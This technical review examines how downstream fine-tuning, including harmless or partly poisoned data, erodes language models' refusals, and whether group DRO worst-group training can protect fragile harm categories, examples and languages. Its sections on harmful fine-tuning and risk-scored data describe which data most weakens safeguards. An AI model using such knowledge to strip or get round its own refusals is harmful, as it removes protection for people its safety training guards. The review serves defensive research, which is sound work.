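# Worst-group training for preserving refusals and other safety behaviour through later fine-tuning

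## How later training weakens refusals, and why an average can hide it

A language model learns to write by predicting the next word in a very large body of text, but this alone does not teach it to refuse a request for malware. Developers add refusals afterwards through refusal training. They collect harmful prompts and pair each with a safe answer (usually a refusal, often with a reason). They then use these pairs, called the safety data, to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it produces such answers. Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the training.

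Many organisations then train the model again for tasks such as assessing loans, answering patients' questions or writing code. Training a safety-trained model further on another task is called downstream fine-tuning. The organisation either downloads a model with public weights and trains it on its own machines, or uploads a data set to a provider, which trains the model and hosts the result. This training can weaken the model's refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful.

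Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known demonstration that later training can weaken refusals, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for a single pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. Before and after this training, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on 100 deliberately harmful examples instead, the share rose to 91.8%.

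It is less clear why harmless data should weaken refusals. Qi and colleagues offered two explanations. One is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of new training to overwrite what earlier training taught. The other is a tension between being helpful and being harmless, so that training for one erodes the other. They also found that higher learning rates and smaller batches, which make training steps bigger or noisier, generally weakened refusals further.

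Newer models have the same weakness, though its size varies widely. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, fine-tuned four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on up to five kinds of harmless data, which gave 16 combinations, and averaged the refusal rate over seven sets of harmful prompts. This average fell in 15 of the 16. Training on maths problems lowered it by at most 5.6 percentage points, while training on Dolly, a general instruction set, lowered it by between 26 and 44. Training on code barely lowered it for Qwen3-4B but cut it from 78.1% to 13.6% for Llama-3.2-3B. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that harmfulness also rose substantially after Dolly training in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

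These figures depend heavily on how the experimenters train and measure. In the *SafeTune* experiments, training on maths lowered Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate by only 2.8 points, but *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) found the same model complying with 34 to 39% of harmful prompts after training on maths. The two papers used different test sets and training settings. Results also vary among published models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) audited seven public derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and found changes in a safety score from 14 points worse to 6 points better. The paper's reported average loss of 4.9 points also counts the raw pretrained model; without it, the average loss is about 3 points. Derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B showed no average loss of safety. Harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals, but finding out whether it has done so in a particular model requires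 testing that model.

### The two-stage experiment

Most research on this problem uses a two-stage design. Experimenters first give a model safety training, then fine-tune it on a downstream task, sometimes mixing harmful examples (a harmful prompt with a compliant answer) into the task data. The poison ratio, *p*, is the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. With 5,000 examples and *p* = 0.1, 500 are harmful and 4,500 belong to the task. The data are entirely harmless at *p* = 0, and researchers call training with any higher *p* harmful fine-tuning.

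They then measure the model's harmful score and task accuracy. The harmful score, where lower is better, is the percentage of harmful test prompts to which the model gives an answer judged harmful, normally by another language model. Task accuracy shows whether the model learned what the user wanted. The harmful score means little without it, since a defence could preserve every refusal by preventing the model from learning anything.

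Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of later training weakening refusals in *Unforgotten Safety*. They safety-trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, then fine-tuned it on three tasks with no defence in place.

| Downstream task | Harmful score, *p* = 0 | Harmful score, *p* = 0.1 | Task accuracy, *p* = 0 | Task accuracy, *p* = 0.1 |
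|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 66.0% | 76.7% | 24.8% | 22.4% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 6.2% | 78.3% | 95.4% | 94.5% |
| Python code | 46.4% | 86.9% | 20.7% | 20.1% |

The choice of task matters much more when the data is harmless than when one example in ten is harmful. Raising the harmful share further adds little, and on maths the harmful score reached 84.8% at *p* = 0.3. The score after harmless maths was 66%, compared with the 16% that Qi and colleagues measured for a Llama-2 model after Alpaca. However, they started from Meta's own chat version, which had been through far more extensive safety training than 10,000 examples. Limited safety training in the first stage probably makes refusals easier to weaken, so results from this design may overstate how much a commercial model's refusals would weaken.

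### Who can defend a model, and when

A developer controls the safety training, so it can try to make refusals harder to remove before anyone else trains the model. This work is done once, as *Antibody* (2026) points out, whereas a defence applied during fine-tuning has to run again for every customer. For models with public weights, it is also the only defence the developer can rely on. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) notes that these models circulate without oversight, so the original developer has no way to enforce anything later.

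Defences during downstream fine-tuning depend on whoever runs the training. A hosted service can add safety data to every customer's upload or restrict how far the weights move. Someone who has downloaded the model can do the same, but may not know of the problem, or may want the refusals gone. Simply mixing in safety data helps only partly. When Qi and colleagues added 500 safety examples to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-grade answers fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning, and 1,000 examples did no better.

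After fine-tuning, anyone who holds the finished weights can attempt a repair. Some repairs take seconds, according to Seth and colleagues, if the repairer also has suitable reference models from before the fine-tuning. A hosting provider has a particular reason to stay able to make such repairs, because earlier defences may work only under certain training settings. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) paired attacks and defences from different phases and found that a single-phase defence rarely carried over to other phases.

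Worst-group training could in principle be applied at either of the first two points. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies it during safety training. It would be most useful there, but it is also hardest to do, because the developer does not yet know the downstream task.

### Average loss and worst-group loss

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from giving the desired answer. For a prompt $x$ with safe answer $y$, and a model with weights $\theta$, the usual loss is

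$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\log \Pr\nolimits_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\Pr_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to that answer. The loss is zero if the model is certain to give it and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Ordinary practice is to choose the weights that make the average loss over all *n* training examples as small as possible. The name for this is empirical risk minimization, or ERM.

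Now divide the safety data into groups, meaning named subsets such as one harm category or one language. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss in group $g$, and $n_g$ the number of examples in it. If every example belongs to exactly one group, the quantity that ERM minimises is

$$\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta).$$

The average loss weights each group by its size, so a group with 5% of the examples gets 5% of the weight, however badly the model does on it. The worst-group loss is the average loss on the group where the model does worst, $\max_g L_g(\theta)$, regardless of that group's size. The goal of worst-group training is to find the model parameters $\theta$ that minimize this loss. The standard method is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which shifts training weight towards the groups with high loss.

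A model can have a high average refusal rate and still answer most harmful prompts of a particular kind. Suppose a test set has 950 common harmful prompts, of which the model refuses 98%, and 50 rare ones, of which it refuses 40%. It refuses 931 of the common prompts and 20 of the rare ones, for an average of 95.1%. Yet it answers 60% of the rare prompts, which make up a twentieth of the test but account for 30 of the 49 failures. If the model had refused 98% of the rare prompts too, the average would have been 98.0%. A fall from 98% to 40% on the rare prompts therefore lowers the average by only 2.9 points, which is easy to mistake for a slight decline across all prompts.

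Choosing a model by its average refusal rate can also lead to the wrong choice. A second model that refuses 94% of both kinds of prompt has a lower average than the first, even though the first refuses only 40% of its worst group. Which model is better depends on what the rare prompts are. The average may be the better guide if they ask for help with something trivial, but it is hard to defend if they concern weapons or come from everyone who writes in a particular language.

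Seth and colleagues found something like this when they fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful prompts fell from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts designed to elicit discriminatory lending, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that cited attributes such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The model had handled these prompts poorly before fine-tuning, so this is only partly a case of lost safety, but the general refusal rate did not reflect either the weak start or the decline. Results can differ just as sharply between broad test sets. After medical training, one of their models refused 79.5% of the harmful prompts in one benchmark and 22.1% in another.

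### The four premises

Because an average can hide a failure, developers have a reason to report results by group. This does not yet show that they should train on the worst group. That conclusion needs a longer argument, which rests on four premises.

1. Safety is lost unevenly. If downstream fine-tuning took the same share of refusals from every kind of request, a model that began even would stay even, and a worst-group objective would have no later imbalance to prevent. Qi and colleagues saw uneven loss across harm categories in 2023, and suggested that hardening the weaker ones might improve safety overall.

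2. The fragile part can be found beforehand. A developer has to choose the groups during safety training, without the downstream data. High loss at that stage may be a poor guide, because Chen and colleagues found examples that the model had learned successfully and then lost. In the example above, both kinds of prompt might stand at 98% on the day of release, and the 40% appear only after a customer's fine-tuning.

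3. Extra training on the fragile part survives later training. The objective lowers a loss at release, while the result that matters is the harmful score after someone else has changed the weights. More practice on rare prompts might root those refusals more deeply. It might also produce a better score on the day of release that fine-tuning wipes out along with the rest.

4. The gain is not paid for in over-refusal or lost in noise. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and defences of other kinds already show the cost. After maths training with *p* = 0.1, two that Alssum and colleagues tested cut the harmful score from 76.7% to about 2%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.3% to 14.4% with one and 18.0% with the other. Noise is a matter of small numbers. A refusal rate of 40% measured on 50 prompts carries a 95% margin of error of roughly 14 points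 either way, against about one point for the 950 common prompts, so the group that a worst-group objective is meant to help is also the one where an improvement is hardest to verify.

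## Whether safety is lost unevenly, and what makes a subgroup fragile

The first premise is that downstream fine-tuning removes more refusals from some kinds of request than from others. Researchers have tested this by dividing requests in three ways. Some sort them by topic, such as malware or fraud, and some by form, usually language. Others pick out the individual prompts whose safe answers disappear, whatever their topic. Any of these methods can produce a fragile subgroup, but some suit worst-group training better than others. A developer can label prompts by topic or language before training begins, but has to fine-tune the model to find out which individual prompts lose their safe answers.

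Whether a loss of safety looks even also depends on how the prompts are grouped. Suppose a test has ten topics with 100 prompts each, and fine-tuning removes the refusals for the ten most indirectly worded prompts in every topic. Each topic's refusal rate falls from 100% to 90%, so a breakdown by topic would show no weak group. A breakdown by wording would show that the model now answers all 100 of those indirectly worded prompts.

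### Topics

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, broke the loss down by topic. Their main subject was a repair that averages the weights of a model before and after fine-tuning, but they also measured what the fine-tuning had done. They used HEx-PHI, the set of 330 harmful prompts in 11 categories that Qi and colleagues built. All the fine-tuning data was harmless, and a classifier judged the answers. These were the shares of harmful answers:

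| Model | Before | After reasoning | After medical dialogue | After code | After tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.2% | 12.4% | 38.9% | 11.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.1% | 17.9% | 12.4% | 8.0% | 8.1% |

Reasoning and medical dialogue were the two fine-tuning tasks that did the most damage. Before fine-tuning, Llama gave harmful answers in only three categories: malware, political campaigning and privacy violation. Afterwards it gave them in all 11, with the largest increases in malware, fraud and political campaigning. Qwen began with harmful answers in more categories than Llama, and also ended with many in fraud and political campaigning.

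The loss was uneven, but it reached every category, so Farn and colleagues concluded that changing the model before fine-tuning would probably not be enough. Strengthening only a model's two or three weakest topics may therefore fail to protect it. Such training could still be useful, because fraud and political campaigning did badly in both models and after both tasks, and a developer could reasonably give them extra attention.

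It is harder to say whether the developer could have identified these categories in advance. Of the three categories where failures grew most, a developer going by Llama's failures before fine-tuning would have picked out malware and political campaigning but missed fraud, and would have wrongly included privacy violation. Those failures were only about four answers out of 330 (1.2%), far too few to rank 11 categories. Even after fine-tuning, each category's rate is based on only 30 prompts, so its margin of error can be up to 18 points either way. The agreement between the two models is better evidence than the result for any one category.

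### Individual examples

Chen and colleagues ignored topics and asked which examples in the safety data a model forgets. They fine-tuned a safety-trained model and, at a series of checks along the way, gave it the prompts from its own safety data again. For each prompt they counted the checks at which a previously safe answer had turned harmful:

$$\text{ForgotNum}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{I}\left(\text{HS}_i^t > \text{HS}_i^0\right).$$

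Here $\text{HS}_i^t$ is 1 if the answer to prompt $i$ is harmful at check $t$ and 0 if it is safe, $\text{HS}_i^0$ is the same judgement before fine-tuning, and the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the inequality holds. A prompt that the model answered harmfully before fine-tuning always scores zero, so ForgotNum counts only safety that the model had and then lost. It is the right measure for the first premise because it excludes any groups of prompts that the model never learned to refuse.

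Chen and colleagues called an example forgotten if its ForgotNum was above zero. This threshold is low, since a single lapse is enough even if the model goes back to refusing. It also makes the number of forgotten examples depend on how often the experimenters check the model. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of safe answers at random, ten checks would label about 18% of stable examples as forgotten.

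To find out whether the same examples are forgotten each time, they compared three fine-tuning runs. Their measure of overlap, the CommonForgotRatio, was

$$\frac{\text{number of examples forgotten in all three runs}}{\text{number forgotten in the run that forgot fewest}}.$$

An overlap ratio of 1 would mean that every example in the smallest set was also forgotten in the other two runs. In one comparison, the task was always judging the sentiment of film reviews, and the poison ratio was 0, 10 or 20%. The model forgot roughly twice as many examples at 10% and 20% as with harmless data, and Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as high. They also found substantial overlap when they held the poison ratio at 10% and changed the task from film reviews to school maths to sorting news articles, with different harmful examples each time.

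The strength of this evidence depends on the overlap expected by chance, which Chen and colleagues do not give. If three runs forgot 20%, 40% and 40% of the examples at random, the expected ratio would be 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the two larger sets each covered 80% of the data, it would be 64%. A high ratio is therefore strong evidence only when the forgotten sets are fairly small.

A more serious limitation of the comparison across tasks is that a tenth of the data in every run taught the model to comply with harmful requests, which could have produced much of the overlap by itself. In the experiments by Alssum and colleagues, the choice of task mattered much less once one example in ten was harmful. The film-review comparison partly answers this objection, because one of its three runs contained no harmful data and still dislodged every example in the common set, but it covers only one task.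 This design does not test whether different harmless tasks dislodge the same examples, which is the question that matters most to a developer whose customers mean no harm.

Chen and colleagues also looked for a reason why some examples are easier to forget. They moved the model's weights and watched the loss on each group, and the loss on the forgotten examples was more sensitive to the change. A standard approximation shows why this matters. If downstream fine-tuning shifts the weights by $\delta$, the loss on safety example $j$ changes by roughly

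$$\ell_j(\theta + \delta) - \ell_j(\theta) \approx \nabla \ell_j(\theta) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H_j\, \delta,$$

where $\nabla \ell_j$ is the slope of the loss at the current weights and $H_j$ describes its curvature. Two examples can have the same low loss on the day of release and very different slopes and curvatures, and the model will forget the steeper one sooner. This fits their observation that the model had learned the fragile examples successfully before losing them. They suspect that safety training had covered these examples too thinly, because they were often of kinds that were scarce in the safety data, and this is their reason for applying group DRO to them.

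The formula also shows that slope and curvature alone can't explain fragility. They depend on the safety example and the model, but $\delta$ depends on the downstream task. An example whose loss rises steeply in most directions will be fragile under almost any task, but if the loss rises steeply in only a few directions, the example will be fragile only under tasks that move the weights in those directions.

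### Languages

The evidence on languages shows how much the downstream task can matter. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, wrote 1,000 harmless question-and-answer pairs with the help of a language model and translated them into eight other languages, from Spanish and Chinese to Tagalog and Irish. They fine-tuned six small models on each version, then gave each model 440 harmful prompts in English and the same prompts in the language of its training. Some of their results for the three smallest models show how little pattern there is. The figures are the shares of harmful prompts with which the model complied, before and after one pass over the data:

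| Model | Training language | English prompts | Prompts in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

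Gemma became less safe in every case. Llama became less safe in English whichever language it was trained in, but it refused more Hindi prompts after training in Hindi. Qwen refused more prompts throughout. This is probably not a gain in safety, because Qwen also began refusing harmless requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the training damaged it.

Testing only in English can miss a loss of safety in another language. Gemma-3-4B, a larger model, generally complied with fewer harmful English prompts after training in other languages. But the version trained on Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as before training.

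Hawkins and colleagues found that in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, compliance with prompts in the training language rose more for widely used languages than for rare ones, with rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.84 over the nine languages. The correlation was not statistically significant in the other four models. Developers have the least safety data for the rarest languages, but a developer who chose the language with the least data as the worst group could easily protect the wrong one.

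The models have at most 4 billion parameters, so the sizes of the changes may not carry over to larger ones. The training was also fairly aggressive. With gentler settings, Gemma-3-1B's compliance with English prompts after Portuguese training rose to 36.8% instead of 72.0%. The dependence on both the training language and the test language is better supported, because it appeared in all three model families. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) addresses the same problem by trying to identify, before training, the multilingual examples that would degrade safety.

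### The downstream data

Two other studies from 2026 examine what makes harmless fine-tuning data weaken a model's safety behaviour. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, started from the fact that safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Fine-tuning data that pairs such a request with a helpful answer trains the model to answer where it would have refused. Harmful fine-tuning does the same, and the model may begin to answer harmful requests too.

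To test this, they took 100 ordinary examples from Alpaca and had a program rewrite each question in four ways, each more likely than the last to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse. They measured that likelihood by the refusal loss, which is the average negative log probability the model gives each token (roughly, each word) of the sentence "I can't fulfill that request". The lower the loss, the more inclined the model is to refuse. At a loss of 1.19 the typical probability per token is about 30%, and at 0.26 it is about 77%. The answers and the amount of training were the same for all four data sets. A language model then graded the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful prompts on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help).

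| Mean refusal loss of the training questions | Share refused before training | Mean harmfulness after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 6% | 1.07 |
| 0.89 | 18% | 1.62 |
| 0.58 | 49% | 1.72 |
| 0.26 | 88% | 2.03 |

Training on the original questions left the score at 1.00. Only the wording of the questions changed, so this is good evidence that the model's initial reluctance to answer is part of the cause. But there was only one training run at each of four levels, and a mean of 2.03 is far below the scores that openly harmful data produces. In a larger comparison on the same model and prompts, 1,000 rewritten examples raised the score to 2.82, while explicitly harmful examples raised it to 4.64.

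The same researchers came closest to testing the effect of format when they inserted alarming keywords into harmless questions, either as a block at the end or scattered through the sentence. With four keywords, the model at first refused 94% of the questions with the block and 91% of those with scattered words. After training on the block version, it failed to refuse only 5% of harmful prompts, compared with 69% after training on the scattered version. This is probably because the model can learn to ignore the end of the question when the keywords are always there, but can fit the answers to questions with scattered keywords only by refusing less in general. A single scattered keyword caused few refusals before training, and training on those questions did little damage. The experiment varied the format of the training data, not of the harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether the model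 stops refusing requests in some formats, such as code or tables, sooner than plain questions.

The rewritten questions are artificial, and it is unclear how much of the damage from ordinary data this mechanism explains. Most everyday instructions do not provoke a refusal. Medical or computer-security data probably contains more instructions that do. This might be one reason medical dialogue weakened Llama so much in the experiments by Farn and colleagues, but they did not test this.

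Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, took ordinary data as it comes and scored each example by how much it would weaken a model. They first made two reference copies of the model, one with extra safety training and one trained on harmful data. The change in weights from the original to each copy gives a "safety direction" and a "danger direction". They then calculated how a single training step on one example, $z$, would move the weights, and compared that movement with the two directions:

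$$s(z) = \sum_m \left( \langle u_m(z),\, v_m^{\text{danger}} \rangle - \langle u_m(z),\, v_m^{\text{safety}} \rangle \right).$$

The sum runs over the weight matrices $m$ that the training adjusts. The movement in each matrix is $u_m(z)$, and the two directions are $v_m^{\text{danger}}$ and $v_m^{\text{safety}}$, all scaled to the same length. The angle brackets measure how closely two directions align. A high score means that training on the example pushes the model towards its harmful copy.

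The scores predicted the damage well. The researchers ranked the examples in the instruction set Dolly and drew five sets of 1,000, ordered from riskiest to safest. Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 71.3% of test prompts after training on the riskiest set, and to 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6% after training on the other four, in order. Across three models, two data sets and two versions of the danger direction, harm fell steadily from the riskiest set to the safest in 10 of 12 cases. The scores also worked across models. When the researchers used Qwen's scores to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B, Llama gave harmful answers to 79.6% of test prompts after training on the riskiest set and 28.0% after training on the safest.

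These results make a fragile subgroup harder to identify, because the same safety training held up or collapsed depending on which thousand harmless examples came afterwards. If the damage comes from the downstream data, the subgroup that suffers most may change with the task, and a developer who identifies it with one simulated fine-tuning run may protect a different subgroup from the one a customer's fine-tuning harms most.

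That conclusion does not necessarily follow, because both studies mainly report totals over all harmful prompts. These totals show that some data does more damage, but not that it damages different refusals. The same refusals could still be lost first, however much damage the data does.

### A property of the example or of the pairing

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, found a way to separate these possibilities, although they studied ordinary text and instructions and not safety data. They fine-tuned models on many tasks, one at a time, and recorded how much each task increased the loss on each of a large number of earlier examples. This gives a table with a row for every task $i$ and a column for every example $j$. If fragility belonged entirely to the examples, a simple product would fill in the whole table:

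$$z_{ij} \approx \alpha_i\, \beta_j,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the forgetting of example $j$ after task $i$, $\alpha_i$ is how damaging the task is, and $\beta_j$ is how fragile the example is. As long as every $\alpha_i$ is positive, each task would then put the examples in the same order, and a developer could learn that order from any one of them. ForgotNum is in effect an estimate of $\beta_j$, and the risk scores describe what makes $\alpha_i$ large. Both could be accurate without any special pairing between tasks and examples.

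For the OLMo models, with 85 tasks and about 140,000 documents, the simple product explained more than half of the variation in forgetting. Adding two more products of the same form, which allows for particular tasks damaging particular examples, raised this to at least 69%. Some examples are therefore consistently fragile, but this accounts for less of the variation than the simple product explains, because the product also captures how some tasks cause more forgetting across all examples.

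The pairing also seems to matter more in better models. Across 19 tasks, three products explained more than 88% of the variation in the older Pythia and MPT models, about 75% in OLMo-7B and about 65% in its successor, OLMo2. If refusals behave like other learned material, a fixed list of fragile examples will be less reliable for current models than for the models researchers have mostly tested it on.

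Jin and Ren could still predict much of the forgetting caused by a new task, but only after measuring it on 30 earlier examples. They predicted the rest from how similar tasks had behaved. Their predictions scored 58 out of 100, against 6 for guessing, on a scale that rewards both catching forgotten examples and avoiding false alarms. A company that hosts fine-tuning could do this for each customer, but a developer could not do it before releasing a model because the customer's task does not exist yet.

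*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, by Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, gives more direct evidence that the pairing of safety data with downstream data matters. They chose safety data that was either similar or dissimilar to the downstream data, as measured by the model's internal representations. Refusals weakened more when the two were similar, and choosing dissimilar safety data lowered the harmfulness score by up to 10.33%. Refusals trained on the same safety examples could therefore survive one customer's fine-tuning better than another's.

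This seems to conflict with another of Jin and Ren's results. They tried to predict forgetting from how similar a task and an example were in wording, internal representations and gradients, and no correlation exceeded 0.1. Both findings can be right, because Jin and Ren asked which individual examples a model forgets, while Hsiung and colleagues asked which collection of safety data makes a model hold up better overall. Still, similarity to the expected task is not yet a reliable way to identify the fragile examples.

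This evidence supports the first premise, that models lose safety unevenly across topics, individual examples and languages. How much of the unevenness comes from the safety examples themselves probably depends on the kind of fine-tuning. Data that contains harmful examples pushes models towards compliance in much the same way whatever the task, and the overlap that Chen and colleagues found suggests that models lose much the same refusals first. With harmless data, the pairing of fine-tuning data and safety examples seems to matter more. It clearly does for languages, where training in Hindi made Llama less safe in English and more cautious in Hindi. Topics fall somewhere in between, since two models did badly on fraud and political campaigning after two quite different tasks.

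A stronger test would fine-tune one safety-trained model on several dozen harmless tasks and record which safety examples it forgets after each, producing a version of Jin and Ren's table for refusals. If a single ranking of the examples by fragility explained most of the table, a developer could find the fragile ones with one simulated fine-tuning run. Otherwise, extra training on the examples that failed in that run would mainly protect the model against tasks similar to the one simulated.

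## Group DRO: how it works and why it overfits

Group DRO is designed for cases where a developer can sort the safety data into groups, such as harm categories, but doesn't know which groups are fragile. Most later work builds on the version in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019). Its experiments used image classifiers and an early language model, so they are dated, but they still show clearly what worst-group training can achieve and how it fails.

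### The objective and the algorithm

With $L_g(\theta)$ again standing for the average training loss in group $g$, group DRO minimizes the worst-group loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; L_g(\theta).$$

The same problem can be written with a set of group weights $q_g$, which are never negative and add up to 1:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{q}\; \sum_g q_g\, L_g(\theta).$$

The two forms are equal because a weighted average of several numbers is largest when all the weight is on the largest number.

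In the second form, $q_g$ can be read as the share of users' requests that fall in group $g$. A low worst-group loss then guarantees a low average loss for every possible mixture of groups. The model should therefore cope if fraud requests are far more common among a customer's users than in the safety data. The guarantee does not cover fraud requests worded unlike those in the training data, or the model after someone else has changed its weights.

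It is also the second form that the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues solves. It starts with equal group weights and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random, with the same chance for every group, and draw one example from it.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that example and multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where the step size $\eta_q$ controls how fast the group weights change.
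3. Divide all the group weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model to lower the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

In practice the steps use small batches of examples. The bookkeeping is cheap, and a run takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

Step 1 differs from ERM. The algorithm samples a group with 50 examples as often as a group with 5,000, so it balances the groups before it reweights them. Any benefit over ERM may therefore come partly from the balancing rather than the reweighting.

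A small calculation shows how the weights move. It is easiest with the form of the update given by Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, which changes every group's weight at once:

$$q_g \;\leftarrow\; \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}.$$

Suppose three categories of refusal have losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, with equal starting weights and a step size of 1. The first update multiplies the weights by $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$, $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$ and $e^{0.9} \approx 2.46$, then divides each result by their sum. The second update repeats these steps from the new weights, with the losses held fixed for simplicity.

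| Category | Loss | Starting weight | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Malware | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Privacy violation | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

If the losses never changed, the weight on privacy would approach 1. In real training the extra weight should bring the privacy loss down, but the group weights lag because they depend on the loss each group has accumulated since the start. Suppose the privacy loss fell to 0.1 right after the second update, below both of the others. The next update would lower privacy's weight only from 0.65 to 0.61, and it would take six updates for that weight to fall level with malware's.

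The weights also depend on loss rather than on whether the model refuses, which could mislead a developer. An answer's loss is summed over its words, so a long safe answer has a higher loss than a short one. Averaging over the words removes the effect of length, but a group whose safe answers vary a lot will keep a higher loss than a group where every answer opens with the same apology. Group DRO could therefore put most of its weight on the group with the most varied answers, even though the model already refuses every request in it.

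### Why fixed weights are not equivalent

Choosing good weights once and keeping them would be simpler than changing them during training. Sagawa and colleagues proved that suitable fixed weights exist if the loss is convex, meaning that along a straight line between any two settings of the model, the loss never rises above the straight line between its values at the two ends. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so suitable fixed weights may not exist for them.

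A simplified version of their counterexample has two equally common groups and three possible models. Model A has a loss of 0 on the first group and 1 on the second, model B has the reverse, and model C has 0.6 on both. Model C has the lowest worst-group loss, 0.6 compared with 1 for the others. If the groups have fixed weights $w$ and $1-w$, the weighted loss is $1-w$ for A, $w$ for B and 0.6 for C. Either A or B always has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so training on the weighted loss never selects C. With a convex loss, a model halfway between A and B would have a loss of at most 0.5 on both groups, so C would no longer have the lowest worst-group loss.

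Even where suitable weights exist, finding them means solving the worst-group problem first. The usual shortcut is to weight each group by the inverse of its frequency, so that every group counts equally. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with group DRO on three data sets in which a convenient shortcut fails for a rare group:

- Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds, which the model has to classify as waterbirds or landbirds. In the training data, 95% of each kind appear against the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show a waterbird on land.
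- CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, which the model has to classify by hair colour. Blond men are rare, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs.
- MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the model has to judge whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. In only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs does the second sentence contain such a word and still follow from the first.

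The experiments used ResNet50, a standard image network, for the photographs and BERT, a language model from 2018, for the MultiNLI sentences. Inverse-frequency weighting did much better than ERM on both sets of photographs and only slightly worse than group DRO. On MultiNLI, it did worse than ERM in both average and worst-group accuracy. The weighting raised the rarest group's share of the training from 0.7% to a sixth, and the model seems to have fitted that group at the expense of the others. Group DRO also draws from each group equally often, but it can lower a rare group's weight once the model has fitted it.

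The mathematical objection to fixed weights is sound, but it mattered little in practice on two of the three data sets. The exception was the language task, the closest of the three to refusal training.

### Why group DRO overfits

Group DRO relies on differences in training loss between groups. A large network can usually fit all its training examples, including rare ones, which brings every group's loss close to zero. The average loss and the worst-group loss are then both as low as they can go, so a model that is optimal for ERM is also optimal for group DRO. Each group weight is multiplied by about $e^0 = 1$ and stops changing, and there is almost no gradient left to reweight.

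Sagawa and colleagues trained models with standard settings until they had fitted the data. With ERM, worst-group accuracy was at least 99.9% on the training examples of all three data sets. On new examples, average accuracy was still high, at 97.3% for Waterbirds, 94.8% for CelebA and 82.5% for MultiNLI, but worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%. Group DRO did about the same. The models correctly labelled all 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land but had not learned to recognise other waterbirds on land.

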